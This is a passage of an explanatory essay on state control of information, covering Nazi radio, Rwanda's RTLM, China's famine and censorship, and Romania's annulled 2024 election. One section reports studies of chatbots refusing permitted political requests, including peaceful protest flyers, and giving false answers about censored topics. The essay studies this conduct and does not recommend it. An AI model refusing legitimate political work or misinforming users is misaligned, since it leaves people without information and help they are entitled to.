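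The difference between radio and the press supports this. Newspapers belonged to many parties and private owners, so the Nazis had to close, threaten or buy them, and some non-Nazi papers were still criticising Hitler when people voted in March. The radio stations already took instructions from the government. If radio had also had many independent owners, Hitler would no doubt have captured it eventually, but probably not in two days.

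The same argument applies to any power over information, including powers a decent government creates for good reasons. Supporters of such a power should ask how their worst plausible successor would use it, and how soon. West Germany responded to this risk after 1945 by making broadcasting hard for a national government to control. The occupying Allies set up regional public broadcasters, whose boards drew members from churches, unions and other groups as well as parties. In 1961, the Constitutional Court blocked Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's attempt to create a national television company under federal control.

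### A private station with friends in government

Hutu-dominated governments had ruled Rwanda since independence in 1962, and the Tutsi minority made up about a tenth of the population. In 1990 a rebel army of Tutsi refugees invaded from Uganda. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) began broadcasting in July 1993, a month before President Juvénal Habyarimana signed a peace agreement with the rebels. It offered popular music, gossip and phone-ins, and soon had more listeners than any other station in the country. Few rural Rwandans could read the newspapers, so most people got their news from radio alone.

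In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus calls RTLM "semi-private". Hutu hardliners linked to the ruling party founded and owned it, and Habyarimana was one of its strongest backers. Ferdinand Nahimana, a co-founder who wrote editorials and gave journalists scripts to read, had previously run the agency that regulated the media. RTLM also shared many staff and much equipment with the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda.

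On April 6, 1994, somebody shot down Habyarimana's plane. Hardliners seized power, and by July soldiers, militias and civilians had killed at least 500,000 Tutsis, along with many moderate Hutus. RTLM effectively became the new government's voice. Its announcers called Tutsis cockroaches, demanded their extermination and made clear that nobody would punish the killers. Sometimes they broadcast the names or locations of people to kill, or the licence plates of cars they were fleeing in.

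Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers, asked other countries to jam the station. American officials considered doing so but decided against it. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) lists the objections that jamming would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and the right to free speech, and that it would cost about $4 million by the Defense Department's estimate. In a May 5 memo, the Pentagon also predicted that jamming would be ineffective, partly because of the mountains.

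The free-speech objection was the weakest of these. Even Holmes made an exception for speech that threatens immediate harm, and telling a militia where to find its victims clearly fits that exception. The timing objection is stronger, though officials do not seem to have relied on it. Straus finds that most of the killing took place in April, so jamming that began after the May memo would have come too late for most victims.

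### 51,000 participants

Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how much of the violence RTLM caused. The station had one transmitter in the capital, Kigali, and another on Mount Muhe in the north-west. He used a digital map of Rwanda's terrain to predict which 90-metre squares could pick up the signal, then worked out the share of each village with reception. He measured participation by counting the people local courts later prosecuted for violence. His data cover 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages.

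The station's founders may have placed their transmitters where they expected the most support, so comparing the north-west with the south would be misleading. The study therefore compares villages within the same commune (a local district) and adjusts for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depend mostly on whether a hill happened to block the signal.

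A village with full reception had about 62% to 69% more prosecutions than one with none. The national effect was much smaller because, on average, only about a fifth of a village could receive the signal. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes the participation of about 51,000 people, or 10% of the total, to the station. The share was 29% for militia violence and 6.5% for killings and attacks by other civilians.

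He also tested other explanations. Reception of Radio Rwanda, which was much less extreme, had no detectable effect on violence, so a radio signal alone was not enough to increase it. To check whether RTLM's former audience was just more likely to face prosecution, he looked at a household survey. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception reported more deaths among their children.

Much of the effect was on people outside the broadcast area. He estimates that RTLM led about 22,000 people to join militias, roughly 16,000 because of reception in nearby villages and 6,000 because of reception in their own. A plausible explanation is that the station persuaded some local leaders, who then went from village to village recruiting others. He found no such spread among civilians outside the militias.

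If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, an assumption Yanagizawa-Drott calls speculative, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths. Based on the Pentagon's estimate of the cost of jamming, preventing all of them would have cost about $80 per life. Even if jamming had prevented only one in twenty, because it started late or worked badly, it would have cost $1,600 per life.

### The critics

Straus objects to the popular image of Rwandans obeying their radios. In 2002 he surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, choosing them at random in 15 prisons. None named radio as the most important reason they took part. Only 15% of those who answered a direct question said that radio had led them to join attacks. Most said that a neighbour, an official or a group of armed men had come to recruit them. He concludes that radio had a "marginal but real" effect, mainly by encouraging hardliners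 and showing who was in charge. He kept to this view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), five years after Yanagizawa-Drott's study.

The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. A man recruited by a neighbour would tell Straus that radio had played no part, even if RTLM had prompted the neighbour to act. Yanagizawa-Drott's method would still count him if he joined a militia. In *Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide*, Rogall (2021) adds support for recruitment in person, estimating that each additional member of an armed group who reached a village drew about seven more civilians into the violence.

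Straus's evidence on timing is less persuasive. He argues that the most inflammatory broadcasts came after mid-May, when most of the killing was over. But he had transcripts of only four broadcasts from the worst month, so he can say little about what listeners heard then. He also compared where the violence started with where people could probably hear RTLM. For one of these comparisons he used trial testimony that the Mount Muhe transmitter was weaker than the 100-watt one in Kigali. According to the official specifications that Yanagizawa-Drott obtained, the Mount Muhe transmitter was ten times stronger.

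Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, questions whether reception is a good measure of listening. People in Zambia and Kenya carried radios to work, and many Rwandans farmed on hillsides, where the signal was better than in the valleys. A militia member in another study listened on the roof of his shop each morning, then climbed down to tell people the news. If such habits were common, villages with good and poor reception may have heard much the same broadcasts.

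But random errors in measuring who listened would normally make radio's effect look smaller than it was. The 10% figure would be too high only if the errors were linked to violence. Danning suggests they could be if people's choice between living on a hillside or in a valley depended on the local terrain, but he has no data showing that it did.

He also reanalysed the data to see whether radio reception helps predict violence. The original model correctly ranks two random villages by number of participants 64.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% when reception is left out. This should reduce confidence in the result a little. However, a typical difference in reception changed participation by only 12% or 13%, and villages differed for many other reasons, so removing reception could easily leave the ranking almost unchanged even if the effect is real.

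Danning also reports a 2017 reanalysis by the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, which compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing. Comparing whole communes hides the differences between neighbouring villages that the original method depends on. An earlier study by Nyseth Brehm did find that the violence began sooner in communes with better coverage.

Danning wrote his article while working for FIRE, an American free-speech group, which is a reason to check his arguments but not to dismiss them. He accepts that RTLM probably had some effect. The 10% figure is best treated as a rough estimate, but no critic has shown that the true figure is zero. If the estimate is about right, most of the genocide would have happened without the station.

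### Why Rwanda is a poor test of openness

RTLM was free to broadcast because powerful people protected it. According to the 2003 judgment of the United Nations tribunal that convicted the station's founders, Rwanda's information minister, Faustin Rucogoza, warned its managers in November 1993 and again in February 1994 to stop inciting hatred. The managers ignored him, and soldiers killed him the day after the president died on April 6. Stronger legal powers would have helped him little against a station the president backed, and after the president's death the killers would have held those powers.

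Rwanda was not a fair test of openness either, because Brandeis's remedy of more speech requires that people can reply safely. The rebels had a radio station, and some Rwandans could hear the BBC, but a Hutu who publicly contradicted RTLM risked being killed as an accomplice of the enemy. On the morning after the president's death, Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music.

Some evidence suggests that other sources of information weakened the station's influence. In communes where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was 6 percentage points higher, the station's effect on violence was about half as large. Yanagizawa-Drott thinks this may be because more people there could read the independent newspapers, of which there were at least 30. But education could have reduced the effect in other ways, and he adjusted only roughly for wealth.

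If an American aircraft had jammed broadcasts over Rwanda in 1994, the next government would not have inherited a censor's office. When a station is directing murders, jamming from abroad is therefore easier to defend than a permanent domestic power to close stations, although another country could abuse the same justification.

### From radio to chatbots and feeds

The German and Rwandan studies measured votes and prosecutions, whereas most of the chatbot experiments measured opinions. The radio studies are therefore stronger evidence that mass communication can change what large numbers of people do, but weaker evidence about AI, because radio worked in ways that a chatbot mostly does not.

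Radio can create common knowledge, as television did in Peru. In Rwanda, listeners also learned from it what the government would allow, and the army and militias made this believable. A chatbot talks to one person in private and cannot promise that nobody will be punished. Its users also choose the subject, which is partly why the covert arguments about basic income had so little effect. Social media feeds are closer to radio because software picks the posts and users can see that a video has a million views. A feed can therefore influence what people think and show them what others are watching.

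AI most resembles radio in how a government could control it. A government with authority over an AI company could demand a change to a chatbot's hidden instructions or a feed's ranking, and the change could reach every user even faster than Hitler's government took over the radio. People today can usually turn to another chatbot or a newspaper, as radio listeners in 1933 could still turn to the press. That protection would be much weaker if every major chatbot had to follow the same official instructions.

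Rwanda also suggests that counting a chatbot's users could underestimate its influence, since most of the people RTLM led to join militias lived outside the villages it reached directly. But they joined through an existing network of armed groups. Without a similar network, a person who changes their mind after a chat may tell nobody, and the study found no measurable spread of this kind among ordinary Rwandan civilians.

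Outsiders could hear RTLM's broadcasts, and recordings of them helped the tribunal convict the station's founders nine years later. With a personalised chatbot, prosecutors would need the company's logs, and a government that had ordered biased answers would have good reason to make sure nobody kept them.

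## China: what state control of information protects and what it costs

China has the most complete system of state information control of any large country. The Communist Party owns or supervises the press, and it makes internet companies police what their users post and now AI companies police what their chatbots write. The party has governed since 1949, so there is a long record of how this control has helped it and harmed everyone else, including through the deadliest famine in history.

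### Harvests on paper

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The state had already merged private farms into collectives and closed the grain markets, so a village whose communal store ran out could not buy food elsewhere. After each autumn harvest, the state took its share to feed the cities, pay for foreign machinery and build up reserves.

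Local officials competed for credit by reporting enormous harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but its later statistics put the figure at about 200 million. Sen (1996), in *Freedom Favors Development*, writes that as the famine approached its peak, the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. In 1959 output per person fell by about 15%, yet the state increased its share of the harvest by more than a quarter.

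During China's Great Famine, village food stores ran out early in 1960 and deaths peaked that spring, but Beijing did not begin a systematic response until the summer. Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*).

Inflated reports were only part of the cause of the famine. Meng and her co-authors calculate that after the state took its share in 1959, the countryside still had an average of 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times the 804 they consider enough to prevent mass starvation. Some places must therefore have had far less than others. Death rates were higher in regions that grew more grain per person.

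They blame a rigid rule. The state set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from more productive regions. By their conversion rate, a population needs about 190 kg of grain per person per year to work normally and about 80 kg to stay alive. Suppose that a rich district expects to harvest 400 kg per person and a poor one expects 230 kg. The state plans to leave both with 190 kg, so it sets quotas of 210 kg and 40 kg. Then both harvests come in 30% short:

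Rich district: 280 − 210 = 70 kg

Poor district: 161 − 40 = 121 kg

In this example, people in the rich district starve even though nobody lied about a harvest and an equal division of the remaining grain would have kept everyone alive. In a rough calculation, Meng and colleagues attribute 32% to 43% of the famine's deaths to this rule. They cite another study that attributes about 16% to political radicalism, which led some provinces to hand over more grain.

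After the famine, the central government ran propaganda campaigns blaming bad weather and corrupt local officials. Local officials did inflate their reports, but the central government had reason to exaggerate how far they had misled it.

### Would a free press have prevented it?

The economist Amartya Sen argues that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He gives two reasons. Newspapers and opposition parties warn the government early that people are going hungry. Elections give it a reason to act, because voters can remove rulers who would never go hungry themselves.

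India is Sen's main example. A famine in Bengal killed 2 to 3 million people in 1943, under British rule, but India has had no substantial famine since independence in 1947, despite several severe crop failures. Sen also compares African countries in the early 1980s. Food production fell by 17% in Botswana and 38% in Zimbabwe, but neither country had a famine. Both had elections and a fairly free press. Sudan and Ethiopia had neither, and both had major famines even though their food production fell by only 11% or 12%.

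Even Mao accepted part of the argument. In 1962 he told 7,000 party officials, "Without democracy, you have no understanding of what is happening down below." A warning in late 1959 could have saved many people because the state had grain to send. By the end of the famine it had used up 30 million tonnes of reserves, enough to feed almost 160 million people for a year at 190 kg each.

But at least one warning did reach Mao in time. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter about the Leap's failures, including exaggerated harvest figures. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against people with similar views, which taught other officials to keep quiet. This suggests that Sen's second reason matters at least as much as his first, because a leader who can punish whoever brings bad news may learn the truth and still do nothing about it.

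Critics also question whether Sen's rule holds without exception. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) challenges it with the case of Bihar, an Indian state where the authorities declared a famine in 1967. Whether Bihar breaks the rule depends on how many deaths make a famine "substantial". *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) discusses Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe, where the government harassed journalists but newspapers would still have reported a famine. If supporters of the rule can decide after a disaster that a country like this was not really democratic, nothing could disprove the rule.

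China has also avoided famine since 1961 without a free press. The state took a much smaller share of the harvest, imported grain and let households store their own food again. So a free press may protect well against famine without being the only protection. It also protects less well against less visible suffering. Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, calls famine the easiest case for his argument, and he has acknowledged that India did much worse against ordinary hunger and illiteracy.

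### What censors delete

Today's censors leave a lot of criticism online. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected posts from almost 1,400 Chinese sites before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Harsh criticism of officials and policies mostly stayed up. Censors concentrated on posts about events that could bring people together outside the party's control, such as protests, and deleted these posts whether they supported or attacked the government.

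After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province. Censors deleted many posts about it, even though the posts had nothing to do with politics. This is close to the best case for state control, since the deletions probably spared some people a needless rush to buy salt. But the censors' rule was to stop crowds from forming, whether or not the information behind them was true.

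The three researchers later tested this by writing their own posts and submitting them to 100 sites. Posts about collective action were again much more likely to be censored, while whether a post criticized the government made little difference. The experiment is stronger evidence than the original observations because the researchers controlled what the posts said.

Tolerating complaints gives the party some of the information it lacked in 1959. Beijing can learn things from an angry post about a corrupt mayor that the mayor would hide. If residents protest against the same mayor, they also see how many of them are angry. Montesinos feared that Peruvian television would create this kind of common knowledge.

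The government also adds posts of its own. In 2017 King, Pan and Roberts analysed leaked emails from a district propaganda office in Jiangxi province, which contained almost 44,000 posts that officials had written while posing as ordinary citizens. The officials hardly ever argued with critics. Most of their posts praised China or the party's history, often in bursts when the authorities feared unrest, which suggests that the aim was to change the subject. The researchers estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year, but this total is uncertain because they extrapolated from one district to the whole country.

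### Censorship that people could avoid

Many Chinese people could get round the censors if they tried. In *Censored* (2018), Margaret Roberts describes how the system relies on friction, which means making information take a little more time, money or effort to reach. A virtual private network (VPN), which reaches blocked sites through a computer abroad, is a nuisance to find and often slow. Most people do not bother to use one, and many never notice what they are missing.

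An outright ban can be less effective because people notice it. When China suddenly blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014, many of its users got VPNs to keep using it. The VPNs also let them reach Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years, and some began reading political material they had not looked for before.

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested how much people want uncensored news. They followed about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities for 18 months and gave a randomly chosen group free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half of that group never activated the access, and the rest spent almost no time on foreign news sites.

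Chen and Yang then encouraged some of the students to read foreign news, mainly through quizzes that paid small rewards for answers they could find there. These students kept reading after the rewards stopped. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about China's economy, and these changes lasted until the end of the study. So the students had underestimated the value of foreign news because they had so little experience of it, rather than simply disliking it.

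These results suggest that access alone will not defeat censorship. The students also passed on little of what they learned, and Chen and Yang calculate that the censorship system could survive even if many more citizens had access. Elite students in Beijing are not typical of China, but they probably had better English and more interest in foreign news than most people.

### What Chinese chatbots refuse

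A chatbot could have removed much of this friction by answering any question in plain Chinese. China's rules are meant to prevent that. Since August 2023, AI services have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that undermines national unity or social stability. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

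Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models' refusal rates ranged from 10% (ChatGLM) to 60% (BaiChuan), with DeepSeek at about 36%. The other models, all American, refused less than 3% of the time.

Some answers were worse than refusals, because a user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing, while one who gets a false answer may stop looking. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

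It is hard to prove that the rules caused these differences. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot explain all of it. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model tested that had been released before the rules took effect. This fits the idea that the rules caused the differences, but one early model is very little evidence, and most of the models date from 2023.

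In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the setting, which was China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. Another experiment varied whether a request would help people organise and whether it supported or opposed the government. Whether it would help people organise affected refusals more, and the models often refused to help even with peaceful pro-government rallies. King, Pan and Roberts had found the same pattern among human censors in 2013.

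But the models also refused some plain criticism that would not help anyone organise. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company has little reason to be as selective as the state, because it risks punishment for allowing too much and gains nothing from letting the government hear complaints. If people come to rely on chatbots to write their petitions and posts, Beijing could lose some of the criticism it has found useful. It could still read users' requests if companies kept them and handed them over, but people who knew this might stop asking.

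Some American models are also less willing to criticize authoritarian rulers. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies, including DeepSeek. *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that on average they refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. The testers were in Australia, where both flyers would have been legal. Two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the political requests, so companies can evidently avoid the problem.

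### State media in the training data

Chinese state media can also influence foreign chatbots without anyone in Beijing or Silicon Valley intending it. Language models learn from vast collections of web pages, and the Chinese state has filled its own press with official text for decades. That text is usually free to read, many newspapers reprint it, and censors remove much of what would contradict it. Russia's Pravda network, by contrast, may be trying to plant material in chatbots on purpose.

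Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this process in six studies. They first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles the state had scripted or promoted, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24%.

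AI companies do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had been trained on such text. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive state-media phrases and asked for the next ten. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases correctly, which would be very unlikely if the phrases had not been in their training data.

To test this material's effect, the team further trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on different sets of Chinese text. After only 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but smaller effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model called it autocratic, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called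 it a democratic country.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They rated the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In a larger test with an AI judge, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These percentages don't measure how much more favourable the answers were or how many were propaganda.

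Chinese writers might also be kinder to their government for reasons unrelated to the state, such as patriotism. The experiment with Llama shows that state text can cause the slant, but not how much of the slant in commercial models comes from state text. A comparison of 37 countries gives some further support for the state's influence. Where a country had less press freedom, models were more likely to favour its government in the country's own language than in English. These tests used older models, but Waight and colleagues report replicating three of the six studies on the newest models available in 2026.

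Pan and Xu found that the language of a question mattered less than where the model came from. Their results seem to conflict with those of Waight's team, perhaps because Pan and Xu measured refusals and Waight's team measured how favourable the answers were. This suggests that China's rules have more effect on what a model refuses, while its state media have more effect on the tone of the model's answers. The rules bind Chinese companies, but state media can affect any model trained on the open web.

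Developers could filter propaganda out of the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers took steps to remove Russian state propaganda, which they believed nobody had done before. Blocking official websites would not be enough in China's case, because only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites. Filtering by content would catch more, but developers would have to decide which opinions count as propaganda, and they could easily remove views that some Chinese people sincerely hold.

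### Does AI make closed states more stable?

Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argues in an essay in the Nepali Times that AI may make closed political systems more stable than open ones. Two decades ago he described the relationship between openness and stability as a J-shaped curve: closed dictatorships were fairly stable, mature democracies were more stable, and countries in between were the most likely to collapse. He thought the early internet helped open systems because it spread information widely. He now argues that AI favors whoever controls the most data and the best models. It might at first weaken both very closed and very open societies, but later strengthen dictatorships and wear down democracies.

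Bremmer's essay is a forecast and offers no measurements. As a remedy, he proposes open-source AI that no government or company controls. But Liu's team found that even Chinese models that anyone can download refused more requests when the setting was China, so people who build on such a model may inherit its restrictions.

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) makes nearly the opposite case. Governments need feedback to notice their mistakes. Democracies get it from elections, opposition parties and the press, while autocracies suppress much of it and rely on statistics that officials have reason to falsify. AI trained on this material would repeat the leader's assumptions back to him and make them seem scientifically precise. The article cites the start of the Covid-19 pandemic as an example. China had built an online system for reporting diseases after the SARS outbreak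 of 2003, but officials in Wuhan did not use it. They punished a doctor who raised the alarm and kept reporting no new cases until important local political meetings were over.

This resembles 1959 more than one would expect after 60 years of improvements in technology. The reporting system could not help because the people who had to report cases were afraid to enter them.

Some direct evidence suggests that censorship weakens the AI that censors use. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes a test in which Eddie Yang used 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and a system that a Chinese company used to score posts for political sensitivity. AI trained on Weibo posts, which people wrote under censorship, was poor at recognising what they might say in a crisis, and adding more of these posts hardly helped. Adding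 Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly. A closed state may therefore need data from open ones to censor well.

In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) adds that foreign posts do not fully solve the problem, because people inside China use puns and code words that people abroad do not need. Platforms still employ human reviewers for ambiguous cases. Control is also expensive. Law cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on public security in 2019, more than its official military budget, though much of that would have paid for ordinary policing.

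Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, raise a statistical objection to predicting who will become a dissident. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the regime and a system classifies 99% of people correctly. Among a million people, it would catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag 9,999 harmless people, so only about 1% of its alerts would be right.

The conclusion that better AI cannot solve this problem seems too strong. With 99.99% accuracy, the system would flag only about 100 harmless people, and half its alerts would be right. A regime willing to question 10,000 innocent people might not mind the errors anyway. The other arguments are more convincing. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and officials give it whatever information makes them look good.

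Officials can also use such systems for their own ends. To protect the public from the virus during the pandemic, China used health codes on people's phones to determine who could travel. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their savings after a corruption scandal, and some planned to protest. Local officials reportedly turned customers' codes red to keep them at home and prevent protests over the scandal.

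### What would count as evidence

Bremmer's argument and the reply could both be right, because the first is mainly about whether closed regimes survive and the second is mainly about whether they govern well. The Great Leap famine killed tens of millions of people and the party stayed in power, so even a catastrophic failure of information does not always bring down a regime.

A government's survival alone is therefore weak evidence for Bremmer's claim. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, Iran's government had AI-driven street cameras in January 2026 but could not prevent protests by millions of people, and it survived by shooting protesters. Better evidence would be that unrest fell more in cities that adopted AI surveillance early than in similar cities that adopted it later, without an increase in police or arrests. Researchers would also have to check that people had not moved their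 opposition out of the cameras' view.

China's protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022 show how easily evidence about state control of information can be misread. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. Within weeks the government dropped most of its restrictions, while the police detained some of the protesters. The surveillance system had failed to prevent the protests, but the party got a clear warning that its policy was unpopular, acted on it and kept power.

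It would support *Spirals of Delusion* if the gap grew between what officials report and what outsiders can measure, such as between harvest reports and satellite images, or if Beijing took longer to respond to the first local signs of trouble. If both got worse in places where AI took over more of the censorship, that would suggest AI was helping to hide problems from the government.

AI might also narrow the gap, because a government can now estimate a harvest from satellite images without asking the officials who would be blamed for a bad one. Truex's *Will AI create permanent dictatorships* includes the argument that automated surveillance could make a government less dependent on human informants, who have their own motives. Such tools would help a government measure crops and traffic more than opinions, which people can hide. They would also not have helped Peng Dehuai, because Mao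 did not want to hear what Peng knew.

Yang's result may also be out of date. His test came before the current generation of language models, which were trained on far more uncensored text and can often interpret a new pun without earlier examples. Researchers could repeat the test with posts from a crisis that began after a model's training ended, and count how many of the posts deleted by human censors the model would have caught. If it caught nearly all of them, censorship would no longer depend much on what Chinese citizens had dared to write before.

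## Romania, 2024: an election annulled over an online campaign

Unlike China's censors, who try to stop people before they organise, Romania's Constitutional Court intervened after more than nine million people had voted. On December 6, 2024, it annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services alleged that hidden money and coordinated accounts had promoted the winner on TikTok. Annulment is a much harsher remedy than deleting a post or fining a campaign because it cancels honest votes along with any that the propaganda won.

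Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round on November 24 with 22.9%. His support in polls had averaged about 5%, according to OSW (2024), a Polish research institute. Elena Lasconi, a liberal, finished second, about 2,700 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on December 2, after a recount. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. On December 6, two days before the runoff, the Court cancelled the whole election, although Romanians abroad had begun voting in the runoff. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) called the decision extreme and pointed out that the same Court had refused to annul the vote four days earlier.

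### What the files alleged

According to the notes, more than 25,000 TikTok accounts took part in a coordinated campaign for Georgescu. VSquare, a Central European network of investigative journalists, reports that they included 797 previously dormant accounts, and that the notes described $381,000 in payments. BROD's *Undermining democracy* (2024) puts the alleged cost of the whole campaign at €1 million, none of which appeared in official spending reports. The notes also mentioned 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems, probably backed by a foreign government, according to DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024).

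*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the Court's main findings, which relied on these notes. The Court found that one candidate had been promoted aggressively through misuse of the platforms' algorithms, and that the videos lacked the labels Romanian law requires on electoral advertising. It also found that the candidate had declared a campaign budget of zero, which contradicted the payments described in the notes.

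Many accounts of the case, including DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025), give Russian interference as the Court's reason. Romania's current president, Nicușor Dan, disputed this on November 27, 2026. Europa FM's *Nicușor Dan* (2026) reports him saying that Russian influence was not the reason for the annulment, and that for the Court's purposes it did not matter whether a state was behind the campaign. If he is right, evidence for or against Russian involvement would not change the strength of the legal case for annulment.

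### What investigators have found since

TikTok told Romanian authorities and the European Commission, the EU's executive, that it had no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts, according to a report by Republicans in the US House of Representatives described in bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*. That is hard to reconcile with TikTok's deletion in December 2024 of a network of 27,217 accounts that had supported Georgescu. A seller of fake engagement ran the accounts, according to VSquare. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) adds that they posted comments on a large scale and also promoted AUR, a far-right party.

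Both statements could be true if TikTok found the accounts later, or could not tell who had hired the seller. The buyer could have been a campaign, a rich supporter or a foreign state. The accounts had only 70,800 followers between them, an average of 2.6 each, so they are unlikely to have reached many voters directly. They could still have made other people's videos look more popular than they were, to viewers and to the software that decides which videos to show.

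There is better evidence about some of the money. Prosecutors have charged a businessman, Bogdan Peșchir, with 265 counts of voter bribery totaling $879,000, more than twice the sum in the intelligence notes. They are treating payments to TikTok users as bribes to voters, so the same money may have funded both propaganda and corruption.

In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one set of the campaign's TikTok videos to the National Liberal Party, the mainstream party Iohannis came from. Through an advertising agency, the party had reportedly paid more than 100 influencers to describe the qualities of a good president without naming anyone. Comments under the videos then named Georgescu. The party said that it had ordered a campaign about civic values and that somebody had hijacked it. This is plausible, since the party had its own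 candidate, who finished fifth. If so, one of the most suspicious patterns in the files, a crowd of influencers reading similar scripts, had a domestic sponsor that did not want to help Georgescu.

In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general, Alex Florența, concluded that a large Russian operation using bots and trolls had influenced the election (Romania Insider, *Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says*, 2025). Nicușor Dan considers Florența's report proof of Russian influence (Cistelican, *Nicușor Dan revine și clarifică declarația privind rolul Rusiei la anularea alegerilor*, 2026). Florența also claimed to have evidence "beyond any doubt" that Horațiu Potra, a mercenary leader accused alongside Georgescu, had links to Russia, including trips to Moscow (Romania Insider, *Case involving ex-presidential candidate Călin Georgescu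 is "most serious in 35 years"*). But those trips do not show who paid for the TikTok videos, and no court has yet ruled on that question.

The court cases of 2026 will not settle it either. In August the High Court cleared the way for the trial of Georgescu, Potra and 20 others for actions against the constitutional order (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). That case mainly concerns an alleged plan to cause violent unrest after the annulment. Even a conviction could not justify the annulment in retrospect, because the judges did not know of the plan when they annulled the election. In November the trial court postponed the substance of the case until December 2. The day after that decision, prosecutors indicted Georgescu for fraud over a €1.1 million payment for a bank guarantee, which has no apparent connection to the election. He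 had been in custody since September 29 (Veridica, *Călin Georgescu, trimis în judecată în dosarul de înșelăciune*).

Prosecutors opened a case on the annulment itself in July 2026, after 600 complaints (Marin, 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*), but they have not named a suspect. In November, AUR published a 432-page report on the annulment (Coșlea, 2026, *Replica lui Nicușor Dan la raportul AUR privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). Dan promised his own report during his election campaign but had not published it by late November 2026.

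AI seems to have played a small part. The Court mentioned the non-transparent use of AI, but the methods investigators have since described are paid influencers, fake accounts and copied comments, all of which existed before chatbots. No AI-made video or text is known to have mattered. TikTok's ranking software is also a form of AI, and it may have helped the campaign a great deal. But nobody outside the company has measured how much of Georgescu's reach came from fake engagement and how much from people who liked his videos.

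### How much proof an annulment needs

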